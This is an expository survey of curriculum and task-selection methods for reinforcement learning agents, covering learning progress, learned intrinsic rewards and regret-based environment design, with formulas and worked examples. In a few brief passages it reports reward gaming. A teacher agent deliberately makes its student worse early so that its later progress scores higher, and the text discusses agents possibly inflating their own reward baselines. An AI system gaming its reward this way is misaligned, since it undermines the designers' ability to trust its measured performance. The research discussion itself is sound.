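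The third test takes a lot of computation. If the agent has solved sixty games and retesting each one takes a hundred episodes, every candidate change requires 6,000 episodes. Schmidhuber expects the search often to spend much more time on these checks than on anything else. He suggests tracking which parts of the solver each task uses, so that a change to one part requires retesting only the tasks that depend on it. This is harder when one network uses the same weights for everything, and *One Big Net For Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2018) later proposed applying PowerPlay to such a network.

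PowerPlay also assumes a definite procedure that decides whether the solver has solved a task. In a game with chance events, success can only be measured as a rate, and a strict test would reject many good changes because of one unlucky episode. A softer variant allows individual skills to get worse as long as average performance on the old tasks doesn't fall. Neither variant requires the new tasks to be worth learning, though Schmidhuber hopes that the skills they teach will make tasks set from outside easier, as a child's play does.

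### Learning a reward across lifetimes

Since discounted improvement amounts to competence added up over a lifetime, a designer can reward the lifetime total directly and look for whatever helps an agent to learn early. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, look for a better reward function. They define the *lifetime return*, G_life, as the return summed over all the agent's episodes instead of just one. The rewards in this sum are *extrinsic*, meaning that they define the task. During its life, however, the agent learns from an *intrinsic* reward, which a second network with weights η calculates. The *optimal reward problem*, which goes back to work by Satinder Singh and colleagues in 2009, is to find

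η* = arg max E over θ₀ and tasks of [ G_life ]

Here θ₀ is the set of random weights each new agent starts with. Nothing except the intrinsic reward carries over between lifetimes, so the reward can score well only by making a new agent learn quickly.

Zheng and colleagues solve the problem with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent updates its policy several times to get more intrinsic reward. In the outer loop, the program calculates how a small change in η would have affected the lifetime return by altering those updates, then shifts η in the direction that raises the return. A lifetime can contain thousands of updates, too many to trace back through, so the program traces only a limited number and uses another network to estimate the return from the rest of the lifetime.

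In one grid world, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged agents to explore places they hadn't visited until they found the goal, whereas two standard curiosity bonuses kept encouraging exploration afterwards. In another world, the agent could collect objects A, B and C, whose values changed from one lifetime to the next. B was never worth collecting, while A's value ranged from −1 to 1 and C's from 0 to 0.5. The learned reward led agents to try A and C in separate episodes and then keep returning to the better one.

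The most interesting evidence for rewarding lifelong improvement comes from a world where A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward for the agent's usual behaviour became negative. This made the policy more random, and the agent adapted faster after the swap. A reward for improvement from one episode to the next would have discouraged this randomness, because its benefit arrives only after the swap. An intrinsic reward trained to maximise the return of single episodes instead of lifetimes did worse in three of the four worlds Zheng and colleagues compared.

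A learned reward passes on knowledge slowly, since each agent still has to learn how to act. RL², a method that trains one policy with memory across many lifetimes, performed better in the same worlds. But when Zheng and colleagues swapped the left and right actions, and the up and down actions, the RL² policy did badly, while new agents could still learn from the intrinsic reward. The reward also worked for agents with extra diagonal moves and for agents that used a different learning algorithm. All of these results come from small grid worlds, where the program could run a great many lifetimes.

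*Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?* (Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues, 2024) uses the same objective but leaves the reward unchanged. Its agent combines two learners. One starts each lifetime with no knowledge and estimates the value of each action from the rewards it receives. The other learns across 500,000 lifetimes which actions are worth trying, usually without seeing the rewards within a lifetime. The agent's policy is an equal mixture of the two. Because the first learner receives only real rewards, its estimates still reflect the reward each action brings.

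Sandbrink and colleagues tested the agent on bandits with ten arms and lifetimes of 100 steps. It scored 87.7 on average, compared with 72.9 for a standard rule that favours rarely tried arms and 59.9 for an agent that chose at random half the time. Its lead over the standard rule is hard to judge, because they report a standard error of 25.9 across five trained models, but their significance test implies a standard error below 1. When one arm was much better in every lifetime, the agent chose it from the first step, much as an animal follows an instinct.

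Sandbrink and colleagues also let payouts change during a lifetime and allowed the second learner to see rewards. The combined agent did best when payouts had a 10% chance of changing at each step. At 20% it matched the standard rule, and at 50% the half-random agent beat it, 17 to 12. They built the combined agent as a model of how animals develop, and they expect that an agent trained across lifetimes to solve the task directly would do better.

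### Revising the reward as training goes on

Zheng's and Sandbrink's methods both require training over many lifetimes. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) wanted rewards to adapt in a single run without resets. He simulated a population of animal-like creatures, called Ents, that eat plants, reproduce and die. They all share one policy network, which keeps learning throughout the run. Each Ent's reward is a weighted sum of seven components, including food, offspring, pain and coins.

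Bailey's algorithm, RULE, changes these weights from mother to offspring. Each Ent inherits a weight θᵢ for every component i and an expectation Eᵢ of how much reward that component should have brought by a given age. When an Ent gives birth, the program compares Eᵢ with the reward Aᵢ she has collected. If Aᵢ is larger, the offspring gets a slightly higher weight and a higher expectation. If Aᵢ is smaller, both go down. Only the weight for pain stays fixed. Ents that cope well have more offspring, so their weights influence more of the experience from which the shared network learns.

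Bailey tested RULE by adding more and more coins to the world. Coins were useless, but the initial reward gave 0.3 for each, and collecting them took time away from eating and reproducing. With fixed rewards, the population died out in every run, even when the network kept learning, because it was still learning to collect coins. With RULE, 18 of 22 populations survived, and the average reward weight for coins fell to 0.04 or less. When coins instead gave energy and made reproduction more likely, their weight rose to the maximum of 1. When coins were strongly poisonous and became common quickly, all 12 populations died out before the rewards could adapt.

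The Ents can influence RULE's baseline, which could encourage cheating. A mother that collects more than expected passes on a higher weight, so the same behaviour brings her offspring more reward. Bailey looked for a steady rise in the weights under constant conditions and found none. He suggests that the need to survive may prevent this, since time spent on one rewarding activity leaves less for others. A single agent that can't die wouldn't have that protection. For such agents, Bailey proposes comparing rewards with expectations over a moving time window, but he hasn't tested this. RULE is also limited to adjusting components that the designer has included.

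With language models, the reviser can be another AI. In *EvoRS* (2026), as a model trains on writing and roleplay, an AI designer examines its recent outputs and rewards, then proposes several changes to the reward system. The old system stays in place unless one of the changes proves better, a test similar to PowerPlay's. *Reward Engine* (2026) builds a reward for an agent that uses software tools, looks for cases that the reward scores incorrectly, and repairs it. It then freezes the reward while the agent works, so the agent can't change the standard partway through, and updates it afterwards. In both papers, "open-ended" describes the kind of task and doesn't imply lifelong improvement.

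### Rewarding the task selector

Most working systems give the policy the ordinary reward of whatever game it is playing, and use improvement, or an estimate of how much there is to gain, only to choose the next task. One reason is that improvement is hard to attribute to individual moves. A thousand episodes of up to 200 moves contain as many as 200,000 moves, with a single measure of improvement at the end, while the task selector may have made only one choice in that time. Another reason is that the selector doesn't play the games, so it can't fail a test on purpose to make later improvement look larger, though it can still choose tasks that make the agent worse.

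Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, train a selector of this kind, which they call a teacher. The agent, or student, takes tests in a fixed set of 10 to 15 environments. The teacher sees the scores p₁, p₂ and so on, sets the parameters of a new training environment, lets the student practise there, and tests it again. If ωᵢ is the change in the i-th score and ω̄ the average change over all m tests, the teacher's reward is

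R = Σ ωᵢ − η · cv, where cv = √[ Σ (ωᵢ − ω̄)² / ((m − 1) ω̄²) ]

The first term is total learning progress, counting losses as well as gains, so the teacher can't increase its reward by alternating between two games. The second, cv, is the coefficient of variation, which measures how unevenly the changes are spread, and η sets the size of the penalty. If there are four tests and every score rises by 0.1, the total is 0.4 and the penalty is zero. If the changes are 0.5, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, the total is still 0.4, but cv is about 2.8. With η = 0.1, the teacher's reward is 0.4 in the first case and about 0.12 in the second.

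The penalty behaves oddly in two situations. The formula divides by the average change, so cv can become very large when the student has almost stopped improving. For example, changes of 0.02, −0.01, 0.01 and −0.01 hardly matter, but they give a cv of 6. The formula also squares the average, so an equal loss on every test gives a cv of zero, just as an equal gain does.

Li and colleagues compared their full system, SHED, with other ways of producing training environments in a lunar-landing game, a two-legged walking simulation and mazes. All the students learned from their environments' ordinary reward, and each could train in only 50 environments before a new student replaced it. Over five runs, SHED's students scored highest on average in test environments they hadn't seen. Because of the 50-environment limit, the experiment tests efficient teaching rather than open-ended learning, and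 SHED's teacher had already practised on earlier students. Li and colleagues also don't report a run without the penalty, so it's unclear how much the penalty contributed to the result.

Li and colleagues tried a much heavier penalty, η = 10, in the lunar-landing game. The teacher began by choosing environments that quickly made the student worse, and the student's scores then rose steadily across all the tests. They think the teacher did this to avoid large penalties for uneven progress later. The first term of the reward did little to discourage this, because a fall followed by an equal recovery adds up to zero. Each new student started untrained, so the teacher couldn't lower the student's initial score, but it could lower the score from which the steady gains began. The students still ended up ahead of those trained by the competing methods.

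## Choosing tasks by learning progress

SHED's teacher had to be trained on earlier students before it could help a new one, but a simpler task selector needs no training. It tracks the agent's competence at each task and chooses the tasks where competence is changing fastest. In the collection of a hundred games, it would mostly skip the sixty that the agent has mastered and the thirty that the agent never wins, because the win rate is steady in both groups.

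### The noise trap

Two older rules send the agent wherever things are new to it or wherever its model of the world predicts badly, assuming it still has something to learn there. Both fail when the agent faces a television showing static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) explains the failure by separating two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as the agent collects data, while *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, which more data cannot reduce. Prediction error includes both, so even a perfect model of the television keeps making large errors.

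Suppose a maze contains a lever and a television. Over four visits to each, the agent's prediction error at the lever falls from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, while its error at the television stays at 1.0. An agent rewarded for error prefers the television from the start, and this preference grows as it learns about the lever. Rewarding novelty has the same problem, because the television never shows the same picture twice. But if the reward is the fall in error between visits, the agent receives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 at the lever and nothing at the television.

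Hou and colleagues turn this into a method by training a second network to predict the average error that the previous version of the model would have made. The reward is this predicted error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. The average is necessary because, as they prove, comparing the current error with a single earlier error can give a negative result even when the model has learned something. In tests with added noise, their agents explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents using the rival methods.

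A robot can get better at predicting without becoming more capable. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, point out that a robot with this kind of curiosity may learn ten ways to push a ball forward instead of learning to push it in ten directions. They therefore measured progress in reaching goals, and most later task selectors have also measured progress in competence.

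### The selection loop

A selector of this kind repeats five steps:

1. Estimate the agent's present competence Cₜ(g) at each task g, and its competence Cₜ₋ₙ(g) at an earlier point, N updates ago.
2. Calculate the *absolute learning progress*, ALP(g) = |Cₜ(g) − Cₜ₋ₙ(g)|.
3. Choose the next task with a probability proportional to ALP(g), but in a fraction ε of cases choose completely at random.
4. Let the agent play the task and update its policy.
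5. Record whether it succeeded.

The random choices matter because the selector can't detect progress on a task that the agent never tries. With ε = 0.3, three games might look like this:

| Game | Earlier competence | Present competence | ALP | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (mastered) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 10% |
| Room with no exit (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Crates (improving) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 80% |

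Suppose the agent gets worse at the maze while practicing the crates game. Its competence falls from 0.95 to 0.80 in the maze and rises from 0.50 to 0.65 with the crates. Both games have an ALP of 0.15, so each gets 45% of the practice. A selector that counted only gains would keep the maze at 10% of the practice while the agent kept forgetting it. The selector follows a fixed rule and receives no reward, so it has no incentive to make the agent forget and relearn.

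### False progress from too few trials

The selector has to estimate competence from wins and losses. Suppose a fourth game is decided by a coin toss, so the agent wins half the time whatever it learns. If each estimate comes from ten episodes, the earlier and later estimates will differ by about 0.18 on average, which is nearly as much as the real progress on the crates. The signed differences would cancel over time, but their absolute values don't, so noise can still keep the agent on the coin-toss game. The mastered maze shows false progress of about 0.07, and the impossible room shows none because the agent loses every time. With 1,000 episodes per estimate, the false progress on the coin toss falls to about 0.02.

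A longer gap between the two estimates also helps, since real progress has more time to build up, but the result then says less about how fast the agent is learning now. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, worked out this trade-off. If each estimate averages n episodes with outcome variance σ², and the gap is Δt, the expected squared error in the measured rate of progress is roughly

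2σ²/(nΔt²) + ¼(μ″)²Δt²

where μ″ is the curvature of the learning curve, meaning how quickly progress itself speeds up or slows down. The first term is noise and shrinks with a longer gap. The second is staleness and grows with it. The sum is smallest at

Δt = (8σ²/(n(μ″)²))^¼

Because of the fourth root, collecting sixteen times as many episodes only halves the best gap.

### Robot arms, mazes and Minecraft

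Baranes and Oudeyer called their system SAGG-RIAC. Its goals were points in a continuous space, such as positions for a robot's hand, so it kept records for regions of the space rather than for individual tasks. After a set number of attempts in a region, it split that region into the two parts that differed most in progress. A region's interest was the absolute difference between summed competence in the older and newer halves of its recent attempts, divided by the number of attempts. In 70% of cases the robot drew a goal from a region chosen with probability proportional to its interest, and in 20% it drew one from anywhere in the space. In the other 10% it chose an interesting region and practised near the goal it had done worst on.

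Baranes and Oudeyer tested SAGG-RIAC on a simulated arm with 15 joints. When the arm could reach nearly all the goals, it learned faster and became more accurate with SAGG-RIAC than with randomly chosen goals. When the goal space was about 100 times the reachable area, SAGG-RIAC was the only one of four methods that still learned efficiently, but at about 400 times, it did worse than random joint movements. They concluded that a person would still have to set rough limits on the goals.

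Early on, some large, mostly unreachable regions included a few reachable points at their edge, which gave them a high average competence. As failures accumulated, the average fell, and the fall counted as interest because interest was based on the absolute value of the change. For a while the robot aimed almost entirely at places it couldn't reach, though this also helped it map the limits of its reach. In later experiments, SAGG-RIAC helped a simulated four-legged robot reach a wider range of positions than the other methods did, and helped an arm with a fishing rod land its float in parts of the water that random casts had missed.

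Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, applied the idea to neural networks with a fixed list of subtasks. Their teacher treats each subtask as an arm of a bandit whose payout is the change in the student's score. Since payouts shift as the student learns, the teacher keeps a running average Q for each subtask and updates it after every visit:

Q ← αr + (1 − α)Q

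Here r is the latest change in score and α sets how quickly old results lose weight. Another estimator fits a line through recent scores and uses its slope as r. None of the estimators tested was best throughout, but choosing tasks by the absolute value of Q improved almost all of them.

In one test, a network learned to add nine-digit numbers, starting from shorter ones. The automatic curriculum beat the best hand-designed one when a single setting controlled the length of both numbers. When the two lengths could vary separately, the manual curriculum was hard to beat, and choosing subtasks evenly did nearly as well. The automatic curriculum had a clearer advantage in a Minecraft maze of four rooms separated by walls and lava. An agent that trained only on the full maze made no progress, and one that practised all five stages evenly learned slowly. The automatic curriculum roughly matched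 a hand-tuned one.

*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) beat these learning-progress teachers at addition by choosing tasks based on how far the student had mastered each one. In the same paper, an agent with an improved learning-progress teacher never got a positive return in any of a series of obstructed mazes.

Kanitscheider and colleagues ran the largest of these early tests, at OpenAI. Their agent had to fetch any of 107 Minecraft items on request, from dirt to diamond tools, and many items require others first. For each item the selector kept a fast running average of the success rate, and a slow one that smoothed the fast one again. Before taking the absolute difference, it passed both through a function that stretches low success rates:

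f(p) = 0.9p / (0.8p + 0.1)

A rise from 10% to 20% then counts about eight times as much as a rise from 60% to 70%. The researchers wanted the agent to learn many items rather than perfect a few. About 90% of practice went to roughly the top fifth of items.

The agent also got an exploration bonus for collecting items it hadn't been asked for, because it otherwise rarely stumbled on the harder ones. They counted an item as learned once the agent succeeded more than 5% of the time:

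| Selection rule | Exploration bonus | Items learned |
|---|---|---|
| Even | None | 17 |
| Even | All items | 43 |
| Even | Items not yet learned | about 70 |
| Progress, gains only | Items not yet learned | 79 |
| Progress, absolute | Items not yet learned | 82 |

Most of the improvement came from the bonus, and selecting tasks by absolute progress added about 12 items. Kanitscheider and colleagues didn't test learning progress without a bonus, so its effect on its own is unknown. Each figure comes from a single run because one run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but they say runs varied little.

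The agent trained with the gains-only selector reached 79 items but did not retain them. When the agent got better at finding saplings, the selector sent it to the surface more often. It then improved at other surface items too, which led the selector to choose those more often. Meanwhile, the agent forgot almost everything it had learned underground. After 1,000 to 2,000 training updates, the selector detected gains underground again, and the agent quickly recovered those skills before the cycle repeated. When the selector used the absolute value of learning progress, occasional practice on old items was enough to prevent this.

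### MAGELLAN

Keeping a separate record for each of 107 items is manageable, but an agent that takes goals in ordinary language could face millions of goals. Kanitscheider and colleagues suggested training a network to estimate progress across such large collections. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) did this with a language-model agent that predicts its own chance of success.

The agent is Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million weights, which they trained by reinforcement learning to act in a text game. A second version of the same model serves as the competence predictor. It reads a goal and a description of the scene, and a small network on top turns its internal representation into a probability Cθ(g). After each episode the program stores the goal and the result r, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It then adjusts the predictor's weights θ to reduce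 the loss

−[ r log Cθ(g) + (1 − r) log(1 − Cθ(g)) ]

on batches drawn from the last 5,000 episodes, with recent ones more likely to be included. If the predictor gave a goal an 80% chance, a success costs it 0.22 and a failure 1.61. The predictor represents related goals similarly, so a success on one also raises its estimates for the others.

To get the past competence, the program keeps copies of the predictor's weights from its last 100 updates. It gives the same goal to the oldest copy and the newest one and takes the absolute difference:

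ALP(g) = | Cθₜ(g) − Cθₜ₋ₙ(g) |

For example, if the predicted chance of success at "grow lion" is 10% with the old weights and 35% with the new ones, the goal's ALP is 0.25, even if the agent has never tried it with these objects. The agent chooses some goals at random and the rest with probability proportional to their ALP. The random share falls from 100% to 20% over training.

Gaven and colleagues built the text game Little-Zoo for this test. It contains water, furniture, plants, herbivores and carnivores. Each goal combines an instruction with the objects in the scene, and there are about 20 million such combinations. Grasping an object takes two actions. Growing a plant takes four, because the agent must fetch water and release it on a seed. A baby herbivore needs a grown plant to grow, and a baby carnivore needs a grown herbivore, so growing a carnivore takes at least ten actions. The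 agent gets at most 15.

Most goals are impossible, sometimes for reasons that aren't obvious. An agent can't grow a coyote in a scene without water, even if a baby coyote is there. In a training set of 25,000 goals, about 20,000 were impossible, 4,000 were for grasping, 800 for plants, 160 for herbivores and 32 for carnivores. An agent that picks goals uniformly at random would try a carnivore goal about once every 780 episodes.

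They compared MAGELLAN with four ways of estimating progress:

| Method | Source of the estimate | Tracks progress for |
|---|---|---|
| Eval-ALP | Separate tests | Each goal |
| EK-Eval-ALP | Separate tests | Each expert-defined group |
| Online-ALP | Results of practice | Each goal |
| EK-Online-ALP | Results of practice | Each expert-defined group |

"EK" stands for expert knowledge. Experts sorted the goals into five groups, one for each of the four kinds of achievable goal and one for all the impossible goals, so these two baselines started with information that MAGELLAN had to discover.

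Separate tests are accurate but can take many more episodes than the training itself. EK-Eval-ALP ran 2,048 tests per group after every 1,000 training episodes, so five groups need about 512,000 test episodes over 50,000 training episodes. At the same rate, Eval-ALP would need 2.56 billion test episodes for 25,000 separate goals. Gaven and colleagues didn't run it and assumed that its error would be zero. MAGELLAN needs no test episodes, and its estimates were about as close to EK-Eval-ALP's as those of the other group-based method. This comparison used averages over each group, so it doesn't show how accurate MAGELLAN was on individual goals.

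The main experiment lasted 500,000 episodes, with eight runs per method. MAGELLAN's agents reached at least 90% success on every kind of goal, while agents trained with Online-ALP or uniform goal selection did not. EK-Online-ALP's agents also reached this level, and they learned faster than MAGELLAN's because the method made its random choices among groups of goals instead of individual goals. Only one group in five was impossible, so far fewer attempts were wasted.

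Gaven and colleagues then tested the estimates on goals the agent had never practised. MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for EK-Online-ALP and 0.53 for Online-ALP, which assigns zero competence to any new goal. MAGELLAN's largest error, 0.30, was on carnivores, because it overestimated how well the agent would generalise. The predictor had also learned to represent impossible goals according to what was missing, such as water or a plant. Learning these representations depended on training the language model inside the predictor. When the language model was frozen, the agents never progressed beyond growing plants.

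The last experiment used one agent trained with MAGELLAN, paused at ten points in its training. At each point, its goals were all replaced with new ones, and training continued with each method for 50,000 episodes. At the first point, the agent was making no progress on any goal, so MAGELLAN's estimates gave it no advantage, and EK-Online-ALP found something to learn sooner. At 150,000 episodes, the agent was just learning to grow carnivores. MAGELLAN's estimates carried over to the new carnivore goals because they were similar to the old ones, and it did about as well as EK-Online-ALP. Later in training, agents that switched to Online-ALP or uniform selection lost some of their skills and didn't recover them within the 50,000 episodes. The new goals all came from the same families as the old ones, so the experiment doesn't show how MAGELLAN would handle an entirely new kind of goal.

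### What recent progress leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of recent progress can lead to poor choices of task. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) gives three conditions under which it is best to pick the task that will improve most from the next round of practice. All tasks must matter equally, practice on one task must not immediately affect the others, and that practice must not change how well the agent learns later. Networks that share weights across tasks usually break the second condition, and a good curriculum breaks the third by using practice on some tasks to improve later learning.

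Suppose another round of practice would raise the agent's competence by 0.10 in a maze and by 0.05 at picking up keys. The rule picks the maze, even if six other games have locked doors that the agent can't open without a key. The rule also estimates future progress from past progress, so it can't rank the thirty games that the agent has never won. All of them show zero progress, even though a little practice might be enough to win some of them but not others.

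Pappalardo and colleagues ask a language model about both problems before training starts. It estimates how much learning each task would help with each other task, and the selector scores a task m as

(recent progress on m) × [w(m) + αD(m)]

where w(m) is the task's own importance, D(m) is the total help it is likely to give with unsolved tasks, and α sets how much that help counts. If six locked-door games give the key a high D, it can overtake the maze. Since zero progress would still make the whole score zero, the language model separately judges which unsolved tasks the agent is ready to attempt. They tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game. When the aim was to learn one particular difficult goal, the method made substantial progress in cases where ordinary learning progress achieved little or nothing. Across all 256 goals the gains were modest, except for an agent that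 could reuse learned behaviours as single steps.

Other recent proposals change what counts as progress. *What to Practice Next?* (2026) uses an agent's passes and failures to infer a profile of its underlying skills, then predicts how much each task would improve that profile. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests measuring competence after the agent has had some time to adapt to a task, though this is still untested. The usual measure would miss an agent's improvement if it kept failing its first attempt at every new maze but needed fewer and fewer attempts to solve each one.

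None of these measures accounts for whether a skill is worth having. An agent that learned to count ever higher or take ever longer detours would register as making steady progress. In Pappalardo's score, the importance w(m) has to be determined separately. Some systems use a language model to identify interesting tasks.

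## Choosing tasks by success rate and regret

A selector that follows learning progress has to measure the agent at least twice on a task before it can rank that task. Other selectors use only the agent's current ability, so one round of tests on the hundred games would be enough for them to find the ten that the agent sometimes wins and start training it on those. But they would also keep choosing a game where the agent has long been stuck at a 50% success rate, which a progress-based selector would drop.

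### Regret and the minimax-regret game

*Regret* is the gap between the best achievable return on a task and the return the agent gets:

Regret(π, θ) = U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π)

Here θ is the task, U_θ(π) is the expected return of policy π on that task, and π*_θ is the best policy for it. If the shortest route through a maze earns 0.91 and the agent's route earns 0.61, the agent's regret is 0.30. Regret is zero for a maze the agent has mastered. It is also zero for a maze with no exit, because even the best policy earns nothing there.

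Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used regret to automate the design of training environments. The developer supplies an environment with open settings, such as the positions of walls, and a designer program chooses these settings to suit the current agent. Randomly placed walls seldom form corridors, so the agent gets little practice with real mazes. A program that minimises the agent's return can block the exit. Blocking the exit doesn't help maximise regret, because an impossible maze has zero regret.

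The designer program and the learner then play a game with opposite aims:

min over π of [ max over θ of Regret(π, θ) ]

At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The learner's policy then has the lowest possible worst-case regret, meaning the furthest it falls below the optimum on any task in the set.

Dennis and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for tasks with clear success and failure. If some policy can solve every solvable task, a minimax-regret policy will solve them all. This requires the gap between the lowest reward for success and the highest reward for failure to be larger than the spread of rewards within either group. Suppose a failed maze gets a reward of 0 and γ is 0.99. With a limit of 69 moves, rewards for success range from 0.505 to 1, so the gap of 0.505 just exceeds the spread of 0.495. With the earlier limit of 200 moves, the reward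 for success can be as low as 0.135, and the condition fails. Failing the longest mazes then adds only about 0.135 in regret, so a minimax-regret policy might fail them if that avoids a larger regret elsewhere.

Both guarantees require exact regret and hold only at equilibrium. A finite game always has an equilibrium, but Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that training is not guaranteed to reach it. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) address this in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* by treating the game as a problem in min-max optimisation, a branch of mathematics that studies when two opposed learning processes converge.

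### PAIRED

To estimate regret, Dennis and colleagues train two learners. The *protagonist* is the agent they want to improve, and the *antagonist* provides a comparison. Their algorithm, PAIRED, repeats four steps:

1. The designer program chooses the positions of the walls, the start and the exit.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in this maze.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return to get the estimated regret.
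4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the designer and the antagonist to increase this number, and the protagonist to reduce it.

If neither learner can reach the exit, both get zero reward, and so does the designer. Discounting also makes the designer start with easy mazes. If only the antagonist can solve a maze, the designer gets 0.91 when the route takes ten moves, but 0.61 when it takes fifty. The designer therefore gets the highest reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, and needs harder mazes once the protagonist has learned that one.

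Dennis and colleagues tested the agents in human-designed mazes. In a labyrinth, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 40% of 50 trials. Agents trained against a return-minimising designer succeeded in 10%, and agents trained on random layouts never succeeded. In another maze, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 18% of trials, and the other agents never did.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If both learners fail a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero, however high the true regret is. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that such a task gives the antagonist no learning signal, so the estimate doesn't improve. The designer can also exploit accidental differences between the two learners. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) found that PAIRED often produced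 simple tracks in a car-racing simulation that happened to favour the antagonist.

### Prioritised level replay and ACCEL

Prioritised level replay (PLR), which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no trained designer. A *level* is one particular layout of an environment. PLR keeps an archive of levels and alternates between two activities:

- It generates random levels, lets the agent play them, gives each a score that approximates regret, and archives those with high scores.
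- It draws levels from the archive, trains the agent on them and updates their scores. It favours high scores, but also levels it hasn't used for a while, since their scores may be out of date.

In the original version, the agent learns from both the random levels and the archive, but in a "robust" variant it learns only from the archive. DeepMind used a form of level replay to train AdA.

Random generation can't build on levels already in the archive, so in 2022 Jack Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues added a third activity in ACCEL. After the agent has trained on an archived level, the program makes a few small random edits, such as adding or removing a wall. It then tests the agent on the edited level and archives that level if its score is high. Small edits to a maze that the agent can only just solve probably produce mazes of similar difficulty, and the edits accumulate over many rounds.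 Jiang shows sequences in which simple levels gradually turned into complex mazes and rough terrain, guided only by regret.

True regret requires the best policy for every level. A search program can find the shortest route through a small maze, but in most environments this is as hard as the original learning problem. PLR and ACCEL therefore use substitutes. The two most common rely on V(oₜ), a network's estimate of the return the agent will still collect after its observation at step t. *Positive value loss* (PVL) averages how much better things went than V predicted, counting steps where they went worse as zero. *Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) uses the highest return R_max that the agent has ever achieved on the level:

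MaxMC = (1/T) Σ (R_max − V(oₜ))

If the agent's best return in a maze is 0.9 and V averages 0.6 along its route, the score is 0.3. If the agent has never reached the exit, R_max is 0 and the score can be positive only if V is negative. This filters out impossible mazes and every solvable maze the agent hasn't yet solved.

### Scoring by p(1 − p)

When success pays 1 and failure pays 0, the regret on a solvable task is simply 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate. A selector that used 1 − p for every task, however, would give impossible tasks the highest score of all. The *learnability score*, p(1 − p), avoids this:

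| Success rate p | Naive score 1 − p | Learnability score p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

One reading of the score is the chance of a useful success, p, times the room left for improvement, 1 − p. It also follows from the policy-gradient update, which multiplies each adjustment by G − b. If the baseline b is the average return p, this factor is 1 − p after a success and −p after a failure. Its average square is

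p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

so the score measures how strongly an average episode pushes on the weights.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether PVL and MaxMC find levels with a high learnability score. Their main environment, JaxNav, simulates a wheeled robot that uses a laser rangefinder to get past obstacles and reach a goal. Using an agent trained with PLR, they collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of the agent's success rate from 0 to 1. They then measured all the scores again in new episodes.

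MaxMC had no correlation with p(1 − p) and a slight positive correlation with the success rate. On solvable levels, regret falls as the success rate rises, so MaxMC tended, if anything, to give higher scores to levels with lower regret. PVL correlated weakly with p(1 − p), but its scores varied so much that many mastered levels ranked about as high as the useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the value network, which has to predict returns for a robot that sees only part of its surroundings.

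The contents of the archives, averaged over training, are clearer evidence than these weak correlations:

| Source of levels | Mean learnability score | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random generation | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| PLR with PVL | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Selection by p(1 − p) | 0.22 | 0.59 |

The highest possible learnability score is 0.25. Levels in the PLR and ACCEL archives scored hardly better than random levels, and the agent could already solve most of the archived levels.

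The last row comes from Rutherford and colleagues' own method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL). In JaxNav, SFL tests the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 100 with the highest p(1 − p), trains on those for 50 updates, and starts again with new levels. The tests add little time because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel and the agent doesn't learn from the tests. An SFL run in JaxNav took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL, and the main comparison gave SFL fewer updates to make up for the difference.

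Rutherford and colleagues tested the trained agents on 10,000 new solvable levels, focusing on the fraction of levels where each agent did worst. In JaxNav, the methods were about equal on average across all levels, but SFL's agents did better on their worst ones. SFL also beat the other methods with four robots and in XLand-Minigrid, a large collection of grid tasks. In ordinary grid mazes, it did better on the worst levels and about equally well on mazes designed by people.

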